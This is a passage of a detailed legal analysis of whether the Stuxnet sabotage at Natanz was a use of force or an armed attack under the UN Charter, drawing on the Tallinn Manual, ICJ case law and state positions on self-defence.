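Foltz (2012), in *Stuxnet, Schmitt Analysis, and the Cyber “Use-of-Force” Debate*, explains that the UN Charter's drafters were worried about harm but thought consequences too subjective a basis for a rule. They prohibited force, a type of instrument, as a shorthand for the violence and destruction that usually come with it. The shorthand worked well enough while weapons caused most of this harm.

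In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that arming and training guerrillas to fight another state is a use of force, but that funding them is not. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it said that the Charter's rules apply to any force, "regardless of the weapons employed". Article 2(4) can therefore apply to an attack carried out by computer, but the Court has never explained when a cyber operation counts as force.

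### Four tests for a cyber operation

The oldest approach classifies an act by the instrument used, so armed measures are force and economic or political ones are not. On a strict reading, even a devastating cyberattack might not count as force, because code lacks the physical character of a weapon. Most commentators reject this reading because it could exclude such attacks. The approach also gives no clear answer for Stuxnet, which was software but caused physical damage as a weapon would.

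A second test is based only on the amount of damage. Foltz, a US Air Force officer, reports that American policymakers and military operators generally favour it because it is easy to apply and states care most about consequences. In 1963 the British lawyer Ian Brownlie similarly argued that chemical and biological weapons count as force because they destroy life and property, even though they need not explode or strike anything. Stuxnet easily meets this test. But states disagree about which consequences are serious, and the test does not clearly separate force from embargoes, which also have consequences.

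Other lawyers ask whether, before computers, only a physical attack could have caused this kind of damage. Foltz objects that this test is hard to apply to hostile acts that break nothing, such as putting false targets on an enemy's radar. It is also hard to apply to Stuxnet, because bombs are not the only other way to wreck centrifuges. A worker with access to the controls can also do it, and the CIA had reportedly been trying to do it with faulty parts. The result depends on whether those methods count as physical attacks.

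The last test depends on the target's importance. On this view, merely breaking into a system on which a country's vital interests depend, such as its power supply or air traffic control, can be evidence of hostile intent and trigger the right of self-defence. If an enrichment plant is important enough, the Americans used force as soon as their software began mapping the computers at Natanz, before it had damaged anything. The test has a large drawback, because it would classify much ordinary spying as force, and international law does not prohibit spying as such.

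### The Tallinn Manual

The most influential attempt to settle these questions is the *Tallinn Manual*. After the 2007 cyberattacks in Estonia, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn invited experts, directed by Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, to set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The Washington Times (2013) reported that twenty researchers, including several senior military lawyers from NATO countries, spent three years on the first edition, which deals with the gravest operations. The second edition, published in 2017, adds everyday incidents that fall short of force. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, nineteen experts wrote the second edition.

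Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, served in both groups. He writes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that every expert had to agree to the wording of each rule, and that the commentary below it records where they differed. The first group came mostly from North America and Europe. After criticism, the second included members from Thailand, Japan, China and Belarus. The Dutch government also arranged meetings where more than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, could comment on the draft, though the experts did not have to adopt the comments.

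The Manual is not binding, and neither NATO nor any government has to share its authors' views. "States make law, not scholars," Schmitt told The Washington Times. Kliem quotes him making a larger claim elsewhere, that the Manual reflects the "teachings of the most highly qualified publicists", a phrase from the International Court's list of sources. Both statements can be true, since a court may consult scholars without being bound by them. The Manual is good evidence of what specialists in this field think but weaker evidence of what states accept, on which the record is still thin. In *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, Khotcholava (2026) counts only 37 states that have published positions on international law in cyberspace.

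A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is under way. CCDCOE invited experts to contribute in 2021, with Schmitt again in charge. One reason he gave, according to the University of Reading, was that states "are taking stands through their pronouncements and practice". His fellow general editor is the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose Just Security profile still described the project as ongoing in August 2026. The 2017 edition remains current until the new one is finished.

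### The rule on scale and effects

Rule 11 of the 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, which became Rule 69 in the 2017 edition, makes a cyber operation a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. The manual takes the phrase "scale and effects" from the *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice used it to distinguish armed attacks from less grave uses of force. The manual uses it instead to distinguish uses of force from acts below that threshold. The rule decides little by itself, because applying it requires already knowing which non-cyber operations are uses of force.

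The commentary goes further, classing acts that injure or kill people, or that damage or destroy objects, as "unambiguously uses of force". It excludes trivial harm under a *de minimis* rule, but the experts set no minimum, writing only that mere inconvenience or irritation is never enough. One burnt-out office router would presumably fall below the threshold, but it is hard to see how the loss of about a thousand centrifuges, the usual estimate for Natanz, could.

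The experts named Stuxnet in their commentary to Rule 10, which restates Article 2(4). They wrote that the clearest cases of wrongful cyber intervention in another state's affairs are operations that amount to force, "such as the employment of Stuxnet". Schmitt confirmed to The Washington Times that the group was unanimous on this, although it split over whether the damage was severe enough to make it an armed attack.

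The newspaper's report is also the source of a common error. Its opening sentence attributed to the Manual the claims that the sabotage was an act of force and that it "was likely illegal under international law", but the Manual makes only the first claim. Schmitt reminded the reporter that the Charter prohibits force "except in self-defense", and when the experts discuss whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, they expressly leave open the possibility that anticipatory self-defence justified it. The mistake spread quickly. In Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran*, the lawyer Dan Joyner quoted the newspaper and took Schmitt to mean that the operation had violated Article 2(4).

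Rule 10 makes cyber operations that amount to force unlawful, but the prohibition has exceptions, and the experts did not decide whether one applied to Stuxnet. A reader who overlooked the exceptions would reasonably conclude that the experts had condemned Stuxnet, especially since the sentence about it comes from a discussion of wrongful intervention. Joyner may be right that the sabotage was illegal, but to show it he must also argue that no exception covers it.

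### Schmitt's factors

Many cyber operations damage nothing, and for those the experts borrowed a method that Schmitt had published in 1999. It predicts what states will call force, rather than defining force, based on how closely an operation resembles armed attack rather than economic or political pressure. Schmitt listed seven factors, and the Manual has eight. The experts stressed that these are "not formal legal criteria" and that states may weigh others. Foltz applied the original seven to Stuxnet to see how well the method worked, even though the physical damage already seemed to settle whether Stuxnet was a use of force.

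**Severity** clearly favours classifying Stuxnet as a use of force. The worm physically damaged equipment in a programme that Iran regarded as critical, and the setback lasted. Foltz thought the damage fairly minor and contained, and saw no apparent risk to staff, but this understates the danger because the machines contained toxic gas.

**Immediacy** counts against calling Stuxnet a use of force, though less than Foltz supposed. States worry most about harm that arrives before anyone can negotiate, whereas Stuxnet came in at least three waves over ten months and took weeks or longer to do its damage. Foltz concluded that Iran had adequate time to limit the harm and seek a peaceful settlement. That is doubtful, because a government can't negotiate over an attack it doesn't know about. Foltz also wrote before Symantec had described the valve attack, which was much quicker.

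On **directness**, he saw a clear causal link between the worm and the broken centrifuges. The effects of economic sanctions, by contrast, depend on markets and on many people's decisions. Even if the attackers only meant to wear out the rotors so that they failed later, the false commands led to the cracks without anyone having to make a further decision.

**Invasiveness** also supports calling Stuxnet a use of force, since the worm crossed a border and entered a secure plant with no internet connection. But Foltz cautions that Stuxnet would have been just as invasive if it had only collected information. States do not treat spying as force, so invasiveness can't distinguish the sabotage from the espionage that preceded it.

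He was probably too confident about measurability. He thought the losses could be identified and quantified despite the centrifuges' high failure rate, but that failure rate makes it hard to tell which losses the worm caused. In a comment on Joyner's article, the lawyer Marco Roscini wrote that it was still unclear how much damage Stuxnet had done, and that Iran claimed there was little or none.

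The sixth factor, **presumptive legitimacy**, is whether the law generally tolerates conduct of this kind, as it does propaganda and espionage. States do not customarily accept damage to their nuclear plants by other countries, and Kliem notes that the Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Foltz hesitated because other states could lawfully seize and destroy Iran's banned nuclear goods if they found them abroad, and because Iran was running its centrifuges in defiance of the Council. He conceded that these points may bear more on whether the force was lawful than on whether Stuxnet was a use of force. They surely do, because a victim's misconduct might justify force against it but does not determine whether force was used.

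**Responsibility** matters because Article 2(4) applies only to states. The worm's design strongly suggested that a government was behind it, though in 2012 Foltz could not rule out that Iranian dissidents and freelance hackers had made it together. Evidence that has emerged since makes that very unlikely.

The Manual also considers military character, on which the evidence is mixed. The National Security Agency belongs to the US Defense Department and Unit 8200 to the Israeli army, but their target was officially a civilian fuel plant.

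Foltz concluded that most states would probably call Stuxnet a use of force. He also considered a worm that only made the centrifuges run badly or stop, with the same delay to Iran's programme. Every factor except severity would come out the same, yet he thought it debatable whether states would still see force. Severity alone may therefore decide a case, which makes Schmitt's method much like the simple damage test. Schmitt would partly agree, having called severity "self-evidently the most significant factor". The Manual goes further by making physical harm above the minimum sufficient by itself. For Stuxnet, then, the other factors cannot change the result, despite the doubts about immediacy and measurability.

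Foltz also proposed a new factor, apparent compliance with the laws of war. The worm's makers took care to spare bystanders, which suggested to him that they had planned it as an armed attack. Such care is reasonable evidence that a government was responsible, but it would be a perverse test of force, because careful sabotage would be more likely to count as force than careless sabotage.

### A thousand centrifuges, lost four ways

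One way to test the Manual's rule is to compare different causes of the same loss. Suppose Natanz loses a thousand centrifuges, roughly six cascades, and nobody is hurt. A foreign air force might have bombed them. A technician paid by a foreign intelligence service might have reset the motors by hand, or a worm might have reset them. Or foreign governments might have blocked the sale of spare parts, so that Iran could not replace its machines as they broke.

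| Cause of the loss | Instrument | Damage alone | Equivalence to a physical attack | Importance of the target | Tallinn Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Force | Force | Force | Force | Force |
| Saboteur's hand | Unclear | Force | Unclear | Force | Force |
| Code | Unclear | Force | Unclear | Force | Force |
| Withheld parts | Not force | Force | Not force | Not force | Not force |

Nobody disputes that bombing Iran's centrifuges would have been a use of force. The argument about Stuxnet is largely over which other way of damaging them it most resembles. Two American military lawyers, Gary Brown and Keira Poellet, compared it to a cruise missile and thought that Iran would probably have responded vigorously to one. Kliem compares it to sabotage by hand. He writes that nobody would be discussing war if an American spy or a bribed Iranian had changed the centrifuges' speeds in person.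 He adds that a bombing would very likely have destroyed buildings and killed people, while Stuxnet only broke machines.

Kliem's comparison is the better one, since human agents reportedly helped to get the worm into the plant, but it does not establish his conclusion. An act of sabotage could be a use of force even if people would not talk of war after it. Under the Manual's rule, wrecking a thousand machines counts the same whether a spy or a pilot does it. To show that Stuxnet falls outside Article 2(4), Kliem needs a minimum threshold high enough to exclude sabotage on this scale, and lawyers disagree about whether any threshold exists. Tom Ruys argues that any deliberate projection of lethal force onto another state's territory is enough. Kliem replies that speeding up a centrifuge is not lethal force. That is true, but the same reasoning would exempt a missile fired into an empty warehouse,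 which few people would accept.

Kliem's other reason for a high threshold comes from Mary Ellen O'Connell, who warns that a broad reading of "force" gives states more occasions to respond lawfully with force. Kliem adds that cyberattacks are easy to disguise, so a state might retaliate against the wrong country. This is the most serious objection to the Manual's approach, but it depends on treating every use of force as an armed attack. The United States does so, but the International Court and the Manual do not. On their view, a state can call an operation a use of force without gaining a right to respond with force.

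James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, dissented more bluntly, telling The Washington Times that a cyberattack "is generally not going to be an act of force" and that the experts were writing far ahead of what states actually do. He cited Estonia, whose allies did not treat the 2007 cyberattacks on it as a reason to invoke NATO's mutual defence clause. Those attacks, unlike Stuxnet, broke nothing, so the comparison is weak. His argument about state practice is stronger, since governments have had few such cases to judge.

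Withholding parts is the hardest case for a test based only on damage. It would leave Iran with the same thousand broken machines, yet states refused in 1945 and again in 1970 to classify economic pressure as force. Kliem gives the graver example of a ban on exporting food or medicine, which can kill people. He argues that it is paradoxical to judge cyberattacks by their effects but not embargoes. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein replies that force requires violence. Kliem answers that "violence" is as vague as "force", and that the word fits cutting off medicine better than it fits disabling a weapon from a distance. Roscini distinguishes sanctions, which use an economy as a means of pressure, from cyberattacks that target the economy itself. Kliem is unconvinced, because the harm from bombing a stock exchange would also come mostly from the economic disruption.

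There is a simpler answer for centrifuges. A government that blocks the sale of parts withholds something Iran has no general right to buy, and the machines then fail from wear, whereas a saboteur destroys machines Iran already owns. This distinction explains why sabotage by code belongs with sabotage by hand, but it depends on what the attacker did and not on the amount of damage, so Kliem is right that effects cannot be the whole test. The Manual seems to reflect this difficulty. Its 2013 edition stated that force, whatever it may be, "is not mere economic or political coercion". Kliem points out that the 2017 edition dropped the sentence, although it still appears to presume that such pressure is not force. The distinction also does not resolve his example of a food embargo, where the law rests on what states were willing to agree to and a victim may fairly find it arbitrary.

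The CIA's earlier scheme falls between the last two cases, because Iran's purchase of a doctored part looks like trade but the damage the part does to a centrifuge looks like sabotage. Under the Manual's rule, the scheme is a use of force if the damage is more than trivial. The same rule would cover a number of old covert operations that governments never described as force. Kliem takes the Cold War as evidence that states exclude such operations from Article 2(4), and mentions a Soviet gas pipeline that reportedly exploded in 1982 because of sabotaged American software. This evidence is weak because the pipeline story rests on the word of one former American official, and governments that suffer covert attacks often have their own reasons for keeping quiet.

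### Intervention or sovereignty instead

Stuxnet could be unlawful even if it was not a use of force. Kliem himself writes that, if the reports are true, the United States and Israel certainly violated the principle of non-intervention, which forbids states from coercing one another in matters that each may decide for itself. Roscini's comment on Joyner's article also mentions the duty to respect another state's territory. An operation can break all of these rules at once. The narrower rules appeal to people who want to condemn the sabotage without invoking the law of war.

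The principle of non-intervention fits Stuxnet less neatly than Kliem suggests, because a violation requires coercion. A state coerces another by pressing it to change its mind, and Stuxnet's makers hoped that Iran would not notice any pressure. One could answer that wrecking the machines took away Iran's choice, which is a more drastic kind of coercion. The Manual avoids the problem by treating all force as inherently coercive, but Kliem can't use that answer, since he denies that there was force. A defender of the operation could also argue that Iran was no longer free to decide about enrichment once the Security Council had ordered it to stop.

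Rule 4 of the 2017 Manual, which forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, seems to fit better. The commentary gives the example of an agent who uses a USB stick to put malicious software into equipment on foreign soil, which is very close to what officials and reporters have described at Natanz. The rule requires neither coercion nor a minimum amount of damage.

Not everyone accepts that sovereignty is itself a binding rule. Jensen reports that Colonel Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, regards it as a principle from which binding rules such as Article 2(4) and non-intervention derive, and which a state cannot violate separately. Jensen himself argues that sovereignty means different things in different domains. States treat a foreign aircraft in their airspace as a serious violation, but not a foreign satellite overhead. In cyberspace,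 he thinks, they have so far tolerated activity on one another's networks that does not interfere with inherently governmental functions, though he does not say whether enriching uranium is such a function.

If Corn is right about sovereignty, and if secret sabotage does not coerce, then Iran has a legal complaint about its thousand broken centrifuges only if Stuxnet was a use of force.

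## Whether Stuxnet was an armed attack

A state that suffers an unlawful use of force has a legal complaint, but not automatically a right to strike back. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state under armed attack may therefore use force without waiting for permission and ask its allies to join in, as long as it reports to the Council. On the majority view, a state that has suffered a lesser use of force may not respond with force. The armed attack threshold matters more in practice than the use-of-force threshold, because if Stuxnet crossed it, Iran may have been entitled to use force against the United States and Israel.

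### The gravest uses of force

The Charter does not define "armed attack" either, and most lawyers start from *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels were getting weapons through Nicaragua. The ICJ (1986) rejected this argument. It distinguished armed attacks, "the most grave forms of the use of force", from less grave forms. Sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack if the same acts by regular troops would have been more than a "mere frontier incident". Supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack, though it may be a use of force. El Salvador had not suffered an armed attack, so the United States had no right to use force on its behalf.

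The Court did not explain how grave a use of force must be to count as an armed attack, and its examples involve soldiers and guerrillas rather than damage to equipment. Some scholars, including Yoram Dinstein, would exclude only trivial incidents.

Most governments that have published a position on cyberattacks follow the Court, according to CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a collection of official statements, but they word the threshold differently. Poland refers to the destruction of "property of significant value" and Switzerland to "extensive material damage". France excludes some uses of force whose effects are "limited or reversible". Iran's armed forces said in 2020 that they would claim self-defence if a cyber operation against vital infrastructure were as grave as a conventional armed attack. Apart from an American speech in 2012, these statements date from 2018 or later, so they are only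 indirect evidence of what the law required when Stuxnet was running.

### How the Tallinn experts divided

The 2013 edition of the *Tallinn Manual* discusses Stuxnet in its commentary on Rule 13. It says that, as of 2012, the international community had not clearly and publicly called any cyber incident an armed attack. The manual's experts agreed that the 2007 operations against Estonia had fallen short, but they called Stuxnet "a closer case". Some of them thought it had reached the threshold because of the damage to the centrifuges, unless anticipatory self-defence justified it. They added this proviso because a state cannot claim self-defence against another state's lawful self-defence. The commentary does not record how many experts took this view or why the others disagreed.

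The experts' disagreement over whether Stuxnet was an armed attack is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same commentary, where they agreed that any use of force that damages or destroys property has the scale and effects of an armed attack. They had unanimously called Stuxnet a use of force, and it destroyed property, so by that standard it was an armed attack. But they also wrote that the law is unclear about how much damage an armed attack requires. They probably did not mean the broader statement literally, since it would nearly eliminate the distinction between force and armed attack that they had just endorsed.

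*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) renumbered Rule 13 as Rule 71 and revised some of the commentary. CCDCOE, citing the new commentary, counts an operation as undoubtedly an armed attack if it causes "significant damage to, or destruction of, property", or kills or seriously injures a number of people. The word "significant" largely removes the contradiction, but it doesn't settle the case of Stuxnet, because people can still disagree about whether a thousand unreliable centrifuges are significant.

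### Weighing the damage at Natanz

Most of the experts judged an operation by its effects, not by whether the attacker used a weapon. Suppose a foreign commando team had broken into Natanz, wrecked a thousand centrifuges and left without hurting anyone. Few governments would call that a frontier incident, because the team would have gone deep into the country and destroyed equipment in a guarded plant at the centre of national policy. Schmitt and his colleagues also cite a later ICJ judgment on American attacks against Iranian oil platforms as indicating that an attack on a single military installation might be enough to qualify. Natanz was officially civilian, but it is hard to see why that would make wrecking it less serious.

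The risks the attackers took may also count. The experts included all reasonably foreseeable consequences of an operation, and the British government said in 2021 that "actual or anticipated" destruction, injury and death are relevant. This strengthens the case that the valve attack was an armed attack, because it could have ruined whole cascades even if it never did.

Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone, which weighs against calling it an armed attack. Governments' examples of cyber armed attacks tend to involve deaths. New Zealand's example is an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes "serious damage and loss of life", while Norway and Britain mention aircraft crashes. The centrifuges were also unreliable, and the damage came so slowly that Iran reportedly mistook it for ordinary wear. It seems odd to count such an operation among the gravest uses of force.

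The slowness of the damage is the weakest of these arguments against calling Stuxnet an armed attack. If a foreign state poisoned a city's water and thousands of people died over several months, few would deny that this was an armed attack. The lack of casualties is a better argument, but several governments treat serious physical damage as sufficient even if nobody dies. Denmark, for example, says that a cyber operation may qualify if it causes death, serious injury or significant physical damage.

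The remaining question is how much damage Stuxnet did. If it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, the comparison with the commando raid is persuasive, and I think it was probably an armed attack, though among the least severe. If it destroyed a few hundred machines that would soon have failed anyway, it probably was not. Neither answer warrants high confidence, because it is unclear which losses the worm caused.

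### Adding small attacks together

Because Stuxnet worked in waves over many months, the losses on any one day may have been too small for an armed attack. Iran can rely on the total only if the law allows it to add those losses together.

The Tallinn experts agreed that a victim can treat a series of small incidents as one armed attack if the incidents are related, are large enough when taken together, and were carried out by the same attacker or by several acting together. There must be convincing evidence of all this. Lawyers call this the accumulation of events, or "pin-prick", theory. France and Singapore have since accepted versions of it for cyberattacks. The ICJ did not rule it out in 1986, when it considered whether Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, but found that it had too little information to decide.

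Accumulation is fairly easy to argue for Stuxnet because the waves used related code against the same plant. They could even be treated as stages of a single operation, which would make the accumulation theory unnecessary. Iran could also try to count the CIA's faulty parts, if it could prove their origin, but these reportedly did little damage.

The theory's obvious danger is that a government could save up years of minor grievances and present them as grounds for war. The requirement of convincing evidence limits this danger. Iran would have struggled to meet that requirement in 2010 because the code did not show who had ordered the attacks.

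### The American view

The United States does not recognise a gap between force and armed attack. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in September 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against "any illegal use of force", but that any response must be necessary and proportionate. CCDCOE calls the US position an outlier.

One argument for the American rule is that, under the Court's rule, a state can suffer real violence and have no right to respond with force, which may encourage attackers to stay just below the threshold. The American rule lets the victim respond, and proportionality should keep the response to a small attack small. But O'Connell and Kliem's worry about more retaliation, sometimes against the wrong country, applies directly to this rule. Brazil, which wants a narrow reading of self-defence, warns that problems of attribution could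 make abuses impossible to verify and lead to persistent low-level military action.

The American rule is also awkward for a country that carries out sabotage itself. Koh said that cyber activities causing "death, injury, or significant destruction" would likely count as a use of force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024). If the damage at Natanz was significant destruction, then under the American rule Iran had suffered an armed attack and could respond with necessary and proportionate force, unless the sabotage was lawful on some other ground. The Court's rule, which Washington rejects, would have given the United States more protection.

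An American lawyer could avoid this result by arguing that the destruction was not significant. But the United States would then have trouble calling it force if another state broke a thousand machines in an American plant. The lawyer could also argue that Koh at one point said there is no threshold for "deadly force", and Stuxnet killed nobody. This is a weak basis for an exception, because Koh had just applied the principle to any illegal force. The remaining option is to claim that the sabotage was itself self-defence, which is a separate argument.

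Disagreement about the threshold is itself dangerous. Poché, a US Army lawyer, warned in *This Means War! (Maybe?)* (2013) that a state may launch a cyber operation that it considers far short of justifying force, while the target considers it well past that point, and that the two may end up in open war. Poché wanted the United States to acknowledge its cyber actions more openly. If Iran had applied the American rule to Stuxnet, the attackers would have had little reason to be surprised.

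### What Iran could lawfully have done in 2010

If Stuxnet was an armed attack, Iran could have responded with cyber or conventional force, but only where force was necessary to stop the attack or prevent further ones. The Tallinn experts wrote that a state may not use force if passive defences, such as firewalls, would reliably and completely stop the attack. By late 2010 Iran could remove the worm from its computers, reload its controllers and block the attackers' servers without using force.

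The delay in discovering the sabotage also weakened Iran's case for self-defence. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a worked legal example, describes a state whose power grid fails because foreign intelligence services have tampered with its control system. The state identifies the cause only after it has restored the electricity, and the analysis concludes that force is no longer necessary to repel an attack. In 1986, the ICJ similarly found the American measures against Nicaragua unnecessary, partly because they began months after El Salvador had beaten back the rebels' main offensive.

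Iran's best reply would have been that the attack was not over. Obama had reportedly ordered the sabotage to continue, so Iran would have been right to expect more. Some scholars limit self-defence to ending the current attack, while David Kretzmer argues that a victim may, under certain conditions, use force to forestall future attacks. Even on Kretzmer's view, Iran would have had to choose a target whose destruction made another attack less likely. Disabling the computers on which the attackers were preparing new versions might have qualified, if Iran could have found them. Bombing an American laboratory that had helped to test the worm would have been much harder to defend as proportionate.

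Iran would also have had to identify its attacker before responding with force. The Dutch government says that a state may use force in self-defence only if the attacker's identity is "sufficiently certain". The Tallinn experts set a somewhat easier test, a reasonable judgement based on what the victim knew at the time. Iranian officials had good reason to suspect the United States and Israel in 2010, but detailed testimony about who ran the operation did not appear until 2012. Schmitt told The Washington Times that the facts of a cyber incident are often "unclear even years in retrospect".

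If Stuxnet was a use of force but not an armed attack, Iran's main remedy was countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to make the other state stop breaking the law. Iran might have suspended a treaty obligation owed to the United States, or disrupted American government computers without causing damage. It could not have recruited an ally to use force on its behalf, because the ICJ held that lesser uses of force do not justify a forcible response by third states. The Court expressly left open what the direct victim may do, so Iran could have argued that it was entitled to a small forcible reply. The Tallinn experts rejected this view, allowing force in self-defence only against an armed attack.

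Countermeasures are risky because a state that directs them at the wrong country is itself breaking the law. Iran could have avoided that risk by limiting itself to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats. But it had no diplomatic relations with the United States or Israel, so it had little to withdraw from either.

Iran would have had much the same options even if Stuxnet was not a use of force. CCDCOE points out, in discussing the power grid, that a victim has the same unilateral responses to force below the level of an armed attack as to other breaches of international law. Iran would only have had to show that the sabotage broke some other rule, such as the one protecting its sovereignty.

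Whether or not Stuxnet was an armed attack, Iran could have complained to the Security Council, which can order measures against any threat to the peace. The complaint would almost certainly have failed, because the United States could veto any resolution and the Council had itself ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. But a complaint would have put Iran's legal position on record. In 1986 the ICJ treated El Salvador's long delay in declaring itself the victim of an armed attack as evidence that it had not seen itself as one at the time. Iran said publicly that the worm had done little or no damage, so it would have faced the same difficulty if it had later claimed self-defence.

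## Whether self-defence or another legal ground could excuse it

Neither the United States nor Israel admits to Stuxnet, so neither has offered a legal defence of it, and others have had to work out what that defence might be. If Stuxnet was a use of force, only self-defence or the authority of the Security Council could make it lawful. If it was a lesser breach, such as a violation of Iran's sovereignty, the attackers could also call it a countermeasure or plead necessity. Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, examined most of these grounds and found that none applies. His conclusion is hard to reject, although his argument about countermeasures is more open to dispute than the rest.

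### Anticipatory self-defence

Iran had no nuclear weapon when Stuxnet was running, so the most obvious claim would be anticipatory self-defence, which means using force against an attack that is imminent but has not yet landed. Lawyers usually begin with the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The *Tallinn Manual* notes that the rebels' attacks were already under way, so Britain was not anticipating one. Webster's formula still became the classic test for anticipatory self-defence, and the Nuremberg tribunal cited it with approval.

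Rule 15 of the 2013 Tallinn Manual, which became Rule 73 in the 2017 edition, allows a state to use force in self-defence once an armed attack "occurs or is imminent". None of the Tallinn experts shared the view of some lawyers that anticipatory self-defence is never lawful, or is lawful only against an attack that has been launched but has not yet arrived. Most of the experts judged imminence by the "last feasible window of opportunity" rather than by hours or days. Under this test, a state may strike when its enemy is clearly committed to attacking and the state will lose the chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts now.

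That window can open long before the attack. The experts imagined a state that learns beyond doubt that another will blow up its main oil pipeline within two weeks by making the controllers raise the pressure. It can't protect the controllers because it doesn't know which flaw the attackers will exploit. But it knows where and when the attackers will meet. The state may strike them there if nothing milder would work.

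It is harder to say whether a uranium enrichment plant can meet this test. The best argument that it can came fifteen years after Stuxnet, when the Lieber Institute published Schmitt's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), which applies the test to Israel's bombing of Iran's nuclear sites that June. Schmitt divided the test into intent, capability and last opportunity. On intent, Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and he thought a state that makes such threats should bear the risk that others believe them. He would also give more leeway to a state whose existence is at stake. On capability, he found it reasonable to count a weapon that the enemy will probably acquire soon, because Iran could assemble a bomb in secret and store it deep underground, where nobody could destroy it.

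This reasoning suits a centrifuge plant fairly well. An outsider can still interfere with uranium while it is in the centrifuges, but a worm is useless once Iran has enriched enough of it for a bomb and moved it elsewhere. If the last chance to stop a nuclear attack comes at the enrichment stage, waiting for a finished missile means giving up any real defence.

But the argument has to relax every part of the test. In the 2013 commentary the experts wrote that a strike on a state lacking "either the means or intent" to attack is preventive and therefore unlawful. Before striking, a state must reasonably conclude that its enemy has decided to attack. In 2007 Iran had no bomb, and American intelligence agencies did not know whether it wanted one. The experts also considered a state that hides malicious software in another's computers to trigger later, and wrote that no attack is imminent if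 that state is only acquiring the ability to attack. A plant that might one day supply material for a weapon is at an even earlier stage.

Roscini adds that neither building nor acquiring a nuclear weapon is an armed attack. He also objects to Koh's reference, in a 2012 speech, to an "imminent threat" of an armed attack. He argues that the attack itself must be imminent, since a threat can exist for decades without anyone acting on it.

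The design of the sabotage is further evidence against a claim of self-defence. The first version of Stuxnet waited for weeks of steady operation before it closed a valve, and the attackers kept wearing out machines for more than two years. A government that believed it had one last chance to prevent a nuclear attack would be unlikely to choose so slow a method. Supporters of the claim could answer that the attackers chose the least force that might work. That would help to show that the force was proportionate, but it also suggests that the attackers expected other opportunities.

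Schmitt found a "colorable" argument that Israel's 2025 attack on Iran was lawful and another that it was not, though the first needed a somewhat liberal interpretation of each condition. By then Iran had a larger stock of enriched uranium than any state without nuclear weapons had ever held, and inspectors could not rule out that it was diverting material. The case for Stuxnet must be weaker, because the programme it targeted was much less advanced. The Tallinn experts nevertheless left open the possibility that anticipatory self-defence justified the worm. The public evidence does not satisfy the conditions in their own commentary, so they may have been cautious about what American and Israeli intelligence agencies knew.

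The United States would have faced another difficulty in claiming to defend Israel, because Rule 16 allows a state to defend another only at the victim's request and only if both are satisfied that an attack is imminent or under way. Nobody sent the Security Council the report that Article 51 requires, either. A state does not lose the right of self-defence by failing to report, but the ICJ said in *Nicaragua* that the absence of a report may suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

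### An attack already under way

Another defence avoids the problem of imminence by claiming that Iran was already attacking the United States and Israel through armed groups it supported. This claim has some basis. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) blames Iran for directing bomb attacks that killed at least 600 Americans in Iraq over eight years. In 2006, Israel fought a war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms and funds.

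Under *Nicaragua*, arming such groups does not amount to an armed attack, but substantial involvement in their attacks can, so the United States could perhaps have met the standard if Iran really directed the bombings in Iraq. But even a state under attack may use force only where it is necessary to deal with that attack. Breaking the centrifuges at Natanz did not protect anyone from roadside bombs or rockets, because the centrifuges played no part in making those weapons.

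Some lawyers avoid this problem by treating the two sides as already at war. Yoram Dinstein held that a state fighting in self-defence may continue until the enemy is no longer a military danger, without having to justify each new attack. Cohen and Shany are more cautious in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, written for Just Security after Israel's attack in June 2025. They reject preventive self-defence and think necessity and proportionality apply throughout a war. But they argue that a state already in an armed conflict may act earlier against a growing danger than a state at peace.

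Stuxnet predates the conflict on which Cohen and Shany base their argument. They date the conflict between Israel and Iran from October 2023 and mention that some put its start in 2018. To apply the argument to Stuxnet, a lawyer would have to show that Iran was at war with the United States or Israel by about 2007. Even then, Schmitt would require a fresh justification for attacking nuclear sites after a lull, because such an attack changes the nature of the conflict.

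### What the Security Council had decided

The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace even if the target has broken no law, so its resolutions on Iran look like a more promising basis. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the Council in February 2006. That July, the Council demanded in resolution 1696 that Iran suspend enrichment. In December it repeated the demand in resolution 1737, which also ordered states to block trade in sensitive nuclear equipment and freeze the assets of people and companies involved in the programme. The Council extended the sanctions in resolutions 1747 (2007), 1803 (2008) and 1929 (2010). Iran kept enriching, and Roscini regards its breach of these resolutions as beyond dispute.

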